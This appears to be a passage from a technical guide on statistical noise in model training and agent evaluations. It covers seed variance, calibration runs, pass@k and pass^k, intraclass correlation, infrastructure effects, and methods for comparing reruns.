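|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 9.0 × *s* | about 90% of the average |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.5 × *s* | 40% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 × *s* | 22% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.7 × *s* | about 5% to 30%, depending on the task |

Most of the improvement comes from the first five runs. Tomilin and colleagues used ten for their main results, and some tasks still had wide intervals.

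An interval can also be narrow by chance. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three because the first three happened to have similar scores. If scores follow a bell curve, three runs give a standard deviation below half the true value 22% of the time, and the error can't be detected from those three scores alone.

These intervals describe the average of many runs, so they are unsuitable for judging a single rerun. If 20 calibration runs of the coding model have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their average has a standard error of 1.5/√20, or about 0.34 points. A rerun that scores one point below the average is about three standard errors away from it, but only two thirds of a standard deviation, which is ordinary. More calibration runs would reduce the standard error without reducing the variation between individual runs.

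### Why variation within one run is no substitute

Verma trained language models by reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs and estimated a standard deviation between seeds of about 5 percentage points. A two-point gain from a single pair of runs is therefore very weak evidence, and confirming it would take far more seeds than most teams run. The estimate comes from one practitioner's projects, and results may vary much less or much more in other set-ups. Even within these projects, the standard deviation with 4-bit weights was only about a third of that with 16-bit weights.

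Verma warns that the spread across successive checkpoints of one run measures something other than seed variance, though using it would avoid the expense of more full runs. Successive checkpoints share the same starting weights and nearly the same history, so they can't show where a different seed would have led. Suppose the last five checkpoints of a run score 33.8, 34.1, 33.9, 34.2 and 34.0%. Their standard deviation is 0.16 points. If a second seed gives an equally steady 31%, the gap is about 19 of these standard deviations, although it may be ordinary for two seeds. Using the variation within a run as the noise floor would therefore flag many sound reruns as divergent. It can also overestimate seed variance, since a run with a high learning rate may fluctuate widely around a level that every seed reaches.

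The uncertainty from the choice of test questions is no substitute either. If a model answers a share *p* of all possible questions correctly, the 95% margin for a test of *n* random questions is

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions, 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000. Verma chose among checkpoints using a test with about 36 questions per subject. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on trivia questions but 55.6% on a later test with 500 questions. A larger test reduces this error but doesn't reduce the differences between training runs.

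One training run can be enough when training randomness hardly affects the quantity being measured. Verma gives the example of generation speed, where repeated measurements of one trained model show the spread. A claim that training raised accuracy, or that a method is stable, needs training runs with several seeds.

### Fine-tuning on the same data

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests. They measured the spread of the scores. They also measured what they call consistency, the share of test questions on which two of the models give the same answer, averaged over all ten pairs. The table shows seven of the tasks.

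| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 92.0% | 0.07 | 96.0% |
| QNLI | 94.5% | 0.16 | 96.8% |
| BoolQ | 85.1% | 0.24 | 94.8% |
| WiC | 68.4% | 2.83 | 79.1% |
| MultiRC | 79.0% | 12.21 | 76.2% |
| COPA | 73.2% | 12.83 | 67.6% |
| RTE (SuperGLUE version) | 69.6% | 18.22 | 71.8% |

The paper calls the third column a variance, but its formula gives a standard deviation. The formula divides by the number of runs, n, instead of the usual n − 1, which would give values about 12% larger.

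The same model and the same five seeds gave scores with a spread of less than a tenth of a point on one task and 18 points on another. A noise floor measured on one task is therefore of little use for predicting the noise on another. Larger training sets tended to give more stable scores, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). On BoolQ, two models typically disagreed on about 5% of the questions even though their accuracy differed by only a fraction of a point. Zhou and colleagues found no seed that was better across tasks, although some practitioners believe that 42 works especially well.

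Newer, much larger models can vary as widely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After building several new training sets to try to raise accuracy, they repeated one configuration with three seeds. The seed determined the starting values of some of the added weights and the order of the data. The training data, settings, number of steps and test questions stayed the same, and the models answered at temperature 0.

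| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Median reasoning length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 152 |

The scores covered a range of 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training recipe that the team had measured, so the team could no longer support five conclusions it had already written down. One later result, a 6.9-point difference between two recipes, still held. Although this was also smaller than the range, it came from 15 separately trained models instead of one pair.

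Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training noise as about twice the sampling error, which is ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions. If that is a 95% margin, as such figures usually are, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 points between seeds. If the runs also make independent errors, as in Jordan's analysis, luck with individual questions can't add more to the spread between seeds than random sampling of questions would. Real differences in how well the three models do this kind of task would then have a standard deviation of at least √(4.4² − 1.7²), or about 4 points.

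Three runs are too few to estimate any of these values precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation, assuming the results are normally distributed. They measured the standard deviation for one configuration of one model and treat applying it to their other models as an assumption.

### Behaviour can be steadier or noisier than accuracy

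Some of the behaviour Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured hardly changed between seeds. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and at similar length. The length is better evidence of stability, because the language measure was close to its maximum and had little room to vary. But the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41% between seeds.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested a wider range of behaviour. They fine-tuned two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose a budget share, both with and without first asking whether it would spend more than 74%. The score is the scaled difference between the two answers and ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic bias.

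On average, the bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averaging over the three seeds recovered part of the pattern in the original, fully fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. In more than two thirds of cases, combining the seeds preserved the direction of the original bias or left only a difference too small to be significant.

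How much a model's accuracy varies across seeds isn't a reliable guide to how much its behaviour varies, so a team that monitors behaviour, such as how often the model refuses requests, needs a separate noise floor for each measure.

### When some runs fail

Two of the three Greek models scored about 76%. The third scored 68.7%, did much worse at logic, and often left out the final answer line. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that this looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation around an average. They estimate that roughly one run in three fails, but one failure in three runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

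The RTE result in Zhou and colleagues' experiment may be a clearer case. An average of 69.6% and a standard deviation of 18.2 points would fit three runs that scored about 84.5% and two that scored about 47%. A model that always gives the rarer of the two answers scores 47% on this test. On the same task in GLUE, the five runs averaged 84.0%. If this reading is right, two runs learned nothing useful, and no run scored near the 69.6% average.

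When results fall into two clusters like this, the average and standard deviation describe neither. Suppose a share *q* of runs fails and scores *D* points lower than the rest, and each cluster has a standard deviation of *s*. The standard deviation of all the runs together is

√(*s*² + *q*(1 − *q*)*D*²)

Suppose 80% of retrainings of the coding model score about 34%, the other 20% score about 24%, and *s* is 1 point. The average is 32% and the overall standard deviation is √(1 + 0.16 × 100), or 4.1 points. A rule that flags reruns more than two standard deviations below the average flags only scores below 23.8%, so it misses more than half of the failed runs. It also accepts a score of 29%, which is abnormal for this procedure because it is five points from the centre of either cluster.

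Too few calibration runs cause the opposite error. If 20% of runs fail, a set of five will have no failures 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The noise floor then appears to be about one point, so the next run that fails for the usual reason looks like proof that something broke.

Scores from a single trained model can also form clusters. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained game-playing agents with ten seeds per algorithm and game, then had each trained agent play 100 games. With one algorithm, scores in the game Q\*bert averaged 2,425 with a standard error of 54. Despite the small standard error, hardly any games ended near 2,425, because individual agents had two typical results, one well below the average and one well above. In Space Invaders, the two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled all ten agents, so much of the difference lay between seeds. More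 test games per agent would give a better estimate of a Q\*bert agent's average, but only more training runs would show how often each outcome occurs in Space Invaders.

The simplest protection is to look at every score before calculating an average. If the scores form two clusters, the useful figures are the failure rate and the spread among the successful runs. Before seeing the rerun, the team should define a failed run by a sign other than the score, such as a high share of unfinished answers. Otherwise, people can call any disappointing run a failure and leave it out. A rerun that lands in the known failed cluster is not by itself evidence of a new fault, although its weights may be useless. If the usual failure rate is 20%, three reruns in a row would all land there by chance less than 1% of the time, so that result would be a reason to check the rerun procedure.

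### A procedure for calibration runs

1. **Vary what the rerun will vary.** As with restarts from a checkpoint, calibration runs need fresh randomness wherever the rerun has it. In reinforcement learning, this means that they must also generate their own training data. Replaying the attempts of an earlier run would remove the main source of divergence.

2. **Hold everything else fixed.** This includes the training data, settings, number of steps, software versions, number format and stopping rule. The test also has to stay the same, down to the wording of prompts, the length limit and the program that extracts answers. Verma reports a model that beat its starting version by 16.7 points in one answering mode and lost to it by 23.6 when allowed to reason at length first. Another result would not reproduce because an updated library had changed, which initially looked like seed noise.

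3. **Choose the number of runs.** The table shows how well different numbers of runs determine the noise floor. The second column assumes a bell-shaped spread and a measured standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Calibration runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Chance of seeing a failure if 20% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 to 9.4 points | 49% |
| 5 | 0.9 to 4.3 points | 67% |
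| 10 | 1.0 to 2.7 points | 89% |
| 20 | 1.1 to 2.2 points | 99% |

Three runs can be enough to show that a procedure is very noisy, but not that it has little noise. Five are a reasonable minimum for a low-stakes decision, and ten are better if a halt would be expensive. A team that can't do ten runs of one recipe can average the variances of several similar recipes. Four recipes with three runs each give about as much information on the spread as nine runs of one recipe. This assumes that the recipes are equally noisy, which was far from true of Verma's 4-bit and 16-bit versions.

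4. **Test each trained model several times.** If the test involves random sampling, its noise adds to the differences between seeds. Let *s*(test) be the typical standard deviation among repeated scores of one model, *m* the number of tests per model and *s*(averages) the standard deviation of the models' average scores. The variance due to the training seed is

*s*²(seed) = *s*²(averages) − *s*²(test)/*m*

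Suppose a team retrains a coding model ten times and tests each version four times with fresh sampling. Scores for a single version typically have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and the ten averages have a standard deviation of 1.6. The seed variance is 1.6² − 1.0²/4, or 2.31, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A later rerun tested only once should have a standard deviation of √(2.31 + 1.0²), or 1.8 points, so its threshold for a meaningful difference has to be wider than one based on the averages. With few runs, the subtraction can give a negative result, meaning the data can't distinguish the seed's effect from zero.

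The 40 scores in this example come from only ten training runs, so treating them as 40 independent results would make the average look more certain than it is.

5. **Check whether the remaining differences are real.** Jordan's split-half test can show whether the 1.5 points are mostly luck on borderline questions. If they are, a larger test will reduce the noise floor, and it costs much less than more training runs. If the versions really differ in quality, the recipe itself gives uneven results, and a larger test won't help.

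6. **Record every run.** Besides the set-up, the record should include every individual score and every failed or abandoned run. Leaving out the failures makes the noise floor too small. Any change to the model, data, number format or test can change the spread, so the team should add a few new calibration runs after such a change before relying on the old threshold.

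## Measuring the spread of repeated agent runs

Agent runs vary even with the same trained model, tasks and settings, because small differences grow as the agent acts. Before judging a repeated run, it helps to know how much runs without faults vary, in total score and on individual tasks.

### The same 500 tasks, 120 times

Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs. They collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent edits the project's code, and automated tests check whether it has solved the problem. The team combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools. They ran each combination ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature 0. The table shows the average score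 ± the standard deviation of the ten scores, in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
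| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 never reduced the standard deviation, which was higher in four of the six cases. Ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 makes scores noisier, but it clearly doesn't make them repeatable. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's scores by 11 to 15 points, so anyone who chose it for repeatability would have tested a much weaker agent without reducing the noise.

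The team ran two of the models on its own GPUs and Devstral-2 through the developer's hosted service. Scores varied on both, so the spread wasn't specific to one server. In 11 of the 12 settings, the ten scores passed a test for a normal distribution, but a test on ten scores detects only large departures from normality.

Changing the scaffold affected the results far more than chance variation between runs did. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other, so a rerun with a different scaffold tests a different agent.

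### From one phrase to opposite outcomes

Agent runs diverge almost immediately. Pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs with nano-agent first differed at a median position of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such split. The task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

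The agent that wrote "search" guessed a file's path and looked only there. It had the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place. This broke the syntax, and the attempt failed. The agent that wrote "check" searched the whole directory, studied more of the surrounding code and found the right place, and its attempt succeeded.

Two runs can't prove that the phrase caused the failure, because everything after it could also vary. To test that, someone would have to continue many runs from each phrase and compare how often they succeed.

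### The best and worst of several attempts

The usual score for an agent is pass@1, the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt. Two related measures show how much that score depends on luck. For each task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. Suppose an agent attempts a task *m* times and succeeds *c* times. If C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *m*, the estimates are

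pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

The agent's overall figures are the averages over all tasks.

For example, if an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 attempts, there are 45 possible pairs of attempts. Both attempts fail in 15 of these pairs and both succeed in 6. So pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or 67%, and pass^2 is 6/45, or 13%.

For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. If the agent had solved the same tasks every time, all three figures would have been 34.4%. If it had had a 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The real agent was between these two cases, solving some tasks almost every time, others almost never, and many only sometimes. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

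### When a steady total hides unsteady tasks

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tested coding assistants on 32 scenarios (16 tasks, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user). Their quality index averages six measures, five of which are ratings by a language model. The sixth is a formal check, such as whether the project's tests pass. When the team ran an agent based on the model GLM-5.1 five times, the index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. The formal check was much less stable:

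| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Half of the scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. Dividing pass^2 by pass@1 gives the chance that an agent solves a task again after solving it once. Here the result is 59.7% / 72.5%, or 82%, so a scenario that passed in one run would fail in the next about 18% of the time. One such failure is therefore very weak evidence that anything has changed between the runs.

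The total is steadier because successes on some tasks offset failures on others. As in Jordan's formula, a task that an agent solves with probability *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number solved. Two runs disagree on that task with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is exactly twice as much. So if tasks vary independently,

expected number of tasks that change between two runs = 2 × variance of the number solved

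DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks is 7.5 tasks, which gives a variance of about 56. Two ordinary runs should therefore disagree on roughly 110 tasks, even if their totals are only a point or two apart. A long list of tasks that "broke" since the last run is normal for such an agent.

Scores that aren't pass or fail behave the same way. In *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents try to speed up 32 scientific programs. The reward for each is the percentage of running time saved, or zero if the new program gives wrong results. Eight agents attempted every task three times. The standard deviation between rounds was 0.6 to 3.9 points for an agent's overall score and averaged 6.9 to 13.2 points for its rewards on single tasks. Averaging 32 independent tasks should divide the standard deviation by √32, or about 5.7, which gives 1.2 to 2.3 points. The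 observed values extend beyond both ends of that range, as expected with only three rounds.

### Separating difficulty from inconsistency

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure that medical researchers use to check whether a test gives consistent results. It divides the variation in an agent's results into two parts. One part, *s*²(tasks), arises because some tasks are harder than others. The other, *s*²(runs), arises because the agent does not always get the same result on the same task. The ICC is the share that comes from the tasks:

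ICC = *s*²(tasks) / (*s*²(tasks) + *s*²(runs))

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks four times each and solves them 4, 3, 1 and 0 times.

1. Count each success as 1 and each failure as 0, and calculate the variance of the results for each task. This gives 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so the average, *s*²(runs), is 0.125.
2. Calculate the variance of the four success rates (1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0), which is 0.208.
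3. Subtract the part of this that comes from luck, which is *s*²(runs) divided by the number of runs, or 0.031. This leaves 0.177 for *s*²(tasks).
4. Divide 0.177 by 0.177 + 0.125. The ICC is 0.59.

An agent that solved each task twice would have the same average score of 50%, but its ICC would be zero, because knowing the task would not help predict the result. An agent that always solved the same two tasks would have an ICC of 1. The ICC for the formal checks in AgentLens is about 0.37. Mustahsan and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good.

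The ICC also gives a rough noise floor for a test with *N* pass-or-fail tasks and an average score of *p*:

standard deviation of a single run ≈ √((1 − ICC) × *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

If the coding model averages 34% on 500 problems with an ICC of 0.5, the standard deviation of its score across runs should be about 1.5 points. With an ICC of 0.8, it would be 0.9 points.

Mustahsan and colleagues' own formula leaves out step 3, so it overestimates when there are few runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions in one test, their estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. They needed 8 to 16 runs per question for a stable value on easier questions and about 32 on the hardest.

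They also calculate how to divide a fixed number of attempts between tasks and repeated runs. With 400 attempts and typical variances, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. Using more tasks is therefore better for estimating an agent's ability on tasks in general. It matters less for checking a rerun on the same tasks, because their difficulty is the same both times and the only remaining variation is the inconsistency between runs.

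### Do stronger models vary less?

Mustahsan and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, by running each question in GAIA and FRAMES 64 times. GAIA tests reasoning and tool use at three difficulty levels, and FRAMES requires facts from several documents. Each cell of the table gives the figure for GPT-4o first, then GPT-5. The last column shows the chance that two runs give different results on the same question, which is twice *s*²(runs).

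| Test | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 | 23% → 62% | 0.56 → 0.77 | 16% → 11% |
| GAIA, level 2 | 23% → 54% | 0.66 → 0.75 | 12% → 13% |
| GAIA, level 3 | 7% → 44% | 0.30 → 0.63 | 9% → 19% |
| FRAMES | 64% → 77% | 0.74 → 0.50 | 13% → 18% |

GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o on all four but more consistent only on the easiest level of GAIA. On the hardest level, its ICC was twice GPT-4o's, which the paper treats as a sign of reliability, yet its results changed from run to run about twice as often. GPT-4o was consistent there mainly because it nearly always failed. This casts doubt on the paper's advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. The last column measures consistency more directly.

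An agent is least predictable on tasks it solves about half the time. A stronger model solves some of these tasks reliably, but it also begins to solve some that weaker models could not, which become the new borderline cases. Whether the total noise falls depends on how hard the test is for that model. Tests for comparing the best models tend to keep their borderline tasks. For example, in version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents work in a command line, the maintainers removed two tasks because every latest-generation model solved them five times out of five.

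A model's results can be very stable when the test is easy for it. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model at the time, five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, in which an agent operates a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. The model fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, which gives an ICC of about 0.93. Its pass@1 was 87.2%, and allowing five attempts raised the success rate only to 88.0%. The table compares this result with those of three weaker agents on other tests.

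| Agent and test | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| GLM-5.1, AgentLens formal checks | 46.9% | 72.5% | 96.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | 84.0% | 87.2% | 88.0% |

Even GPT-6 Astra used different methods from run to run. In one spreadsheet task, all five runs succeeded, but one took seven rounds of actions because the agent entered formulas row by row, while another took two because the agent filled the whole column at once. A check for identical actions would have flagged some of these successful runs.

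These OSWorld tasks are short, taking about six rounds of actions and 90 seconds each. On the successor benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, the same model took 43 to 53 rounds and 14 to 21 minutes per task and scored 67% to 77%. Aggarwal and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the longer tasks, so this experiment doesn't show how stable those results would be.

A simple model suggests that outcomes vary more between runs when tasks are longer. Suppose every round of actions has the same small chance of ruining the task. If 99% of attempts get through 6 rounds without failing, then 0.99^(50/6), or 92%, get through 50. Two runs would have different outcomes on 2% of the short tasks but 15% of the long ones. Long tasks would vary less than this if agents notice mistakes and recover, as real agents can, and more if one mistake leads to others. Many agents also summarize the earlier part of a long run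 to save space, which is another source of variation. Bjarnason and colleagues' scaffolds did not do this, so even their figures leave it out.

### Noise from the machinery

Some of the variation comes from parts of the system other than the model and the tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner accounts, and concludes that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system.

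Anthropic measured one such cause in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. Each attempt at a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a computer's memory and processors. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the amount recommended for each task, so even a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The company then ran the same Claude model with six different resource settings.

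With the strict limit, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. Tripling the limit reduced this to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than normal noise because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors to 0.5% and made the score 6 points higher than under the strict limit. Fewer crashes alone could not explain this gain; the extra memory also let agents use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing large software packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they start writing a solution, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

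The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Repeated runs on one set-up can't reveal such an effect because they all have the same limit. A sound rerun on a different set-up can differ from the original by several points.

Anthropic recommends setting the shutdown limit above the guaranteed amount, but low enough that the score stays within normal noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used the same method to set resources for version 4.0 and gave every task eight hours, which reduced timeouts and errors.

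Rate limits can have a similar effect. Model providers restrict how many requests a customer can send per minute, and a program that exceeds the limit has to wait and try again. If the wait counts toward an attempt's time limit, it can cause a timeout, so running more attempts in parallel may lower the score. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped each attempt after 120 seconds and counted timeouts as wrong answers, so slow services may explain some of the inconsistency they measured. Anthropic has noticed that scores change with the time of day, probably because traffic affects response times, but has not measured this formally.

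Speeding up the computer an agent uses can also change what the agent does. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the computer's processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but GPT-6 Astra's time per task rose from 90 seconds to 99. Screenshots arrived before menus and windows had opened, so the agent spent time waiting and looking again. The average score hardly changed.

How evaluators handle interrupted runs can affect results as much as the interruptions do. To get 768 scored runs in the first version of Accelerate Bench, Liu and colleagues set aside 215 that ended in API failures and 126 that ended in infrastructure failures. They replace such runs but score failures that the agent causes, including running out of memory. In the second version, they also choose the replacement run in advance and use its result whatever it is, so nobody can keep repeating a task until the agent does well.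 In one case, the model provider's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks. The model scored 59.4% with these tasks counted as failures and 65.6% without them.

Scoring the same finished work again shows how much noise comes from the test itself. Liu and colleagues did this with 96 programs that GPT-6 Astra had written in three runs. The total score had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between two scorings of the same programs, compared with 2.5 between independent runs. Scoring noise therefore accounted for about a third of the variance between runs, although three runs are too few for a precise estimate. Most of the scoring noise came from small differences in timing, but three programs passed in one scoring and failed in the other. Averaging several scorings would reduce this noise without new agent runs.

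### What to pin and log

How the first agent run is set up and recorded determines how useful a later repeat can be. The table lists what to pin (keep the same) and what to log for every attempt, in addition to the serving details that matter for any model output.

| Part of the set-up | Pin | Log for every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, temperature, reasoning effort, token limits | Version the service reports, tokens used |
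| Scaffold | Code version, prompts, tools, maximum number of steps | Full transcript, including what each tool returned |
| Test | Task set, starting files, grading program | Result on each task, final files |
| Container | Guaranteed memory and processors, shutdown limit, network access | Peak memory, reason the attempt ended |
| Timing | Time limit, number of parallel attempts, retry rules | Start time, waiting time, number of retries |
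| Interrupted attempts | Rule for replacing or scoring them | Every attempt, including discarded ones |

Calculating the ICC or pass^k requires the result on each task, not just a total score. With the final files, researchers can also regrade old work after someone fixes the grading program. Terminal-Bench's version numbers show when regrading is enough. A change in the first number means that the tasks or the agent's environment changed, so old results need a rerun. A change in the second affects only the grading, so the old work needs new grades. A change in the third leaves old results valid.

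Some conditions cannot be held constant, such as the traffic on a hosted service or a model that its provider updates without notice. The safest remedy is to rerun the original configuration alongside the new one, alternating between them over several days, so that a slowdown or an unannounced update affects both.

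## Choosing what to compare between two runs

Two agent runs can take different steps, write different code and still solve the same number of tasks. Whether they count as different depends on what is compared, and this choice also determines how much noise the comparison has and which faults it can reveal.

| What to compare | What noise does to it | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing in an exact replay; after a long rerun, sound runs end far apart | Hardware errors, wrong data or settings and false records, but only in a replay |
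| Token sequences | One near-tie can change everything after it | A wrong model, seed or number format, if the checker feeds the recorded text back in |
| Final text | The wording changes constantly, the substance less often | Answers to the wrong question; false facts only if the comparison captures meaning |
| Task outcomes | Borderline tasks change in both directions | Abilities gained or lost on particular tasks |
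| Scores | Changes on single tasks mostly cancel out | Broad gains or losses |
| Research conclusions | Little if the effect is large; they can reverse if it is small or depends on the method | Results that rest on luck or on an unstated choice |

Weights and tokens suit replays, while outcomes, scores and conclusions suit reruns.

The point where two agent runs first differ is nearly useless as a warning sign, because sound runs also diverge early. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents based on four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from several documents. Agreement on the second action was a poor predictor of whether the most common final answer was right (AUC 0.49 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance). Early agreement also doesn't mean that later steps will match. In *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026), rewording a question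 usually left an agent's first action unchanged, but it changed the later reasoning more than altering only the question's layout did.

### Outcomes task by task

Two versions of a model can have similar average scores but differ on many individual problems. If one version of the coding model solves 34% of the problems and another solves 32%, their results may differ on as few as 2% of the problems, or on as many as 66% if they solve entirely different ones. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives similar bounds for classifiers and calls the share of changed predictions "churn".

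Two sound runs also disagree on many tasks, so the churn between versions means little until someone subtracts the ordinary amount. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, do this with the formula

excess disagreement = disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions

One experiment tested a question-answering system before and after enlarging the collection of web pages it searches. The system answered each of 400 questions twice with each collection, and a language model judged whether two answers meant the same thing. Answers from different collections disagreed 21.13% of the time, 10.25 percentage points more than the 10.88% for repeated answers from the same collection.

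Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because, in 800 paired comparisons, 46 answers stopped matching the reference answer and 34 started to match it. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Nearly all of the excess came from 40 questions on which each version gave the same answer both times but the two versions' answers differed. The size of the excess depends on the questions, and a smaller test with trivia questions gave only 2.1 points.

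For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the formula has a simple meaning. If the old version solves a task with probability *p* and the new one with probability *q*, the task's expected excess disagreement is

(*p* − *q*)²

Suppose 20 of the 500 coding problems go from a 90% chance of success to 10%, and another 20 go from 10% to 90%. The average score stays the same, but the excess is 40 × 0.8² / 500, or 5.1 points. If the chance of success instead falls by three points on every problem, the excess is 0.03², or less than a tenth of a point, while the score falls by three points. Comparing tasks is therefore better than comparing scores for detecting large changes on a few tasks, but worse for detecting small changes on many.

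As with any calibration runs, the repeats within each version must include all the ordinary sources of noise, so comparing retrained models requires retraining each version several times, not just repeating the tests.

### Comparing the text of answers

Reports and explanations have no pass-or-fail result, so people often compare them using embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

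*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tested this method for checking work from a computer whose operator may report false results. Claude Sonnet 5 answered each of 30 HotpotQA questions three times. On half the questions, a threshold of 0.608 best separated answers to the same question from answers to different ones. On the other half, this threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

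The harder test used false answers to the question asked. A program compared each submitted answer with five reruns and accepted it if the median distance was no more than 0.608. It rejected only 2 of the 29 false answers. One that it accepted reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles but was only 0.115 from a correct rerun.

A fixed threshold has to be loose enough for the questions with the most variable answers, which makes it far too loose for the rest. Honest answers were typically 0.088 from their reruns and false ones 0.24. Alimoğlu therefore tried a second rule, which computes a new threshold for each submitted answer from the spread of its reruns. It accepts the answer if

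median distance from the answer to the *k* reruns ≤ *μ* + *κ* × *σ*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the distances between all pairs of reruns, and *κ* was set to 1. Five reruns give ten such distances.

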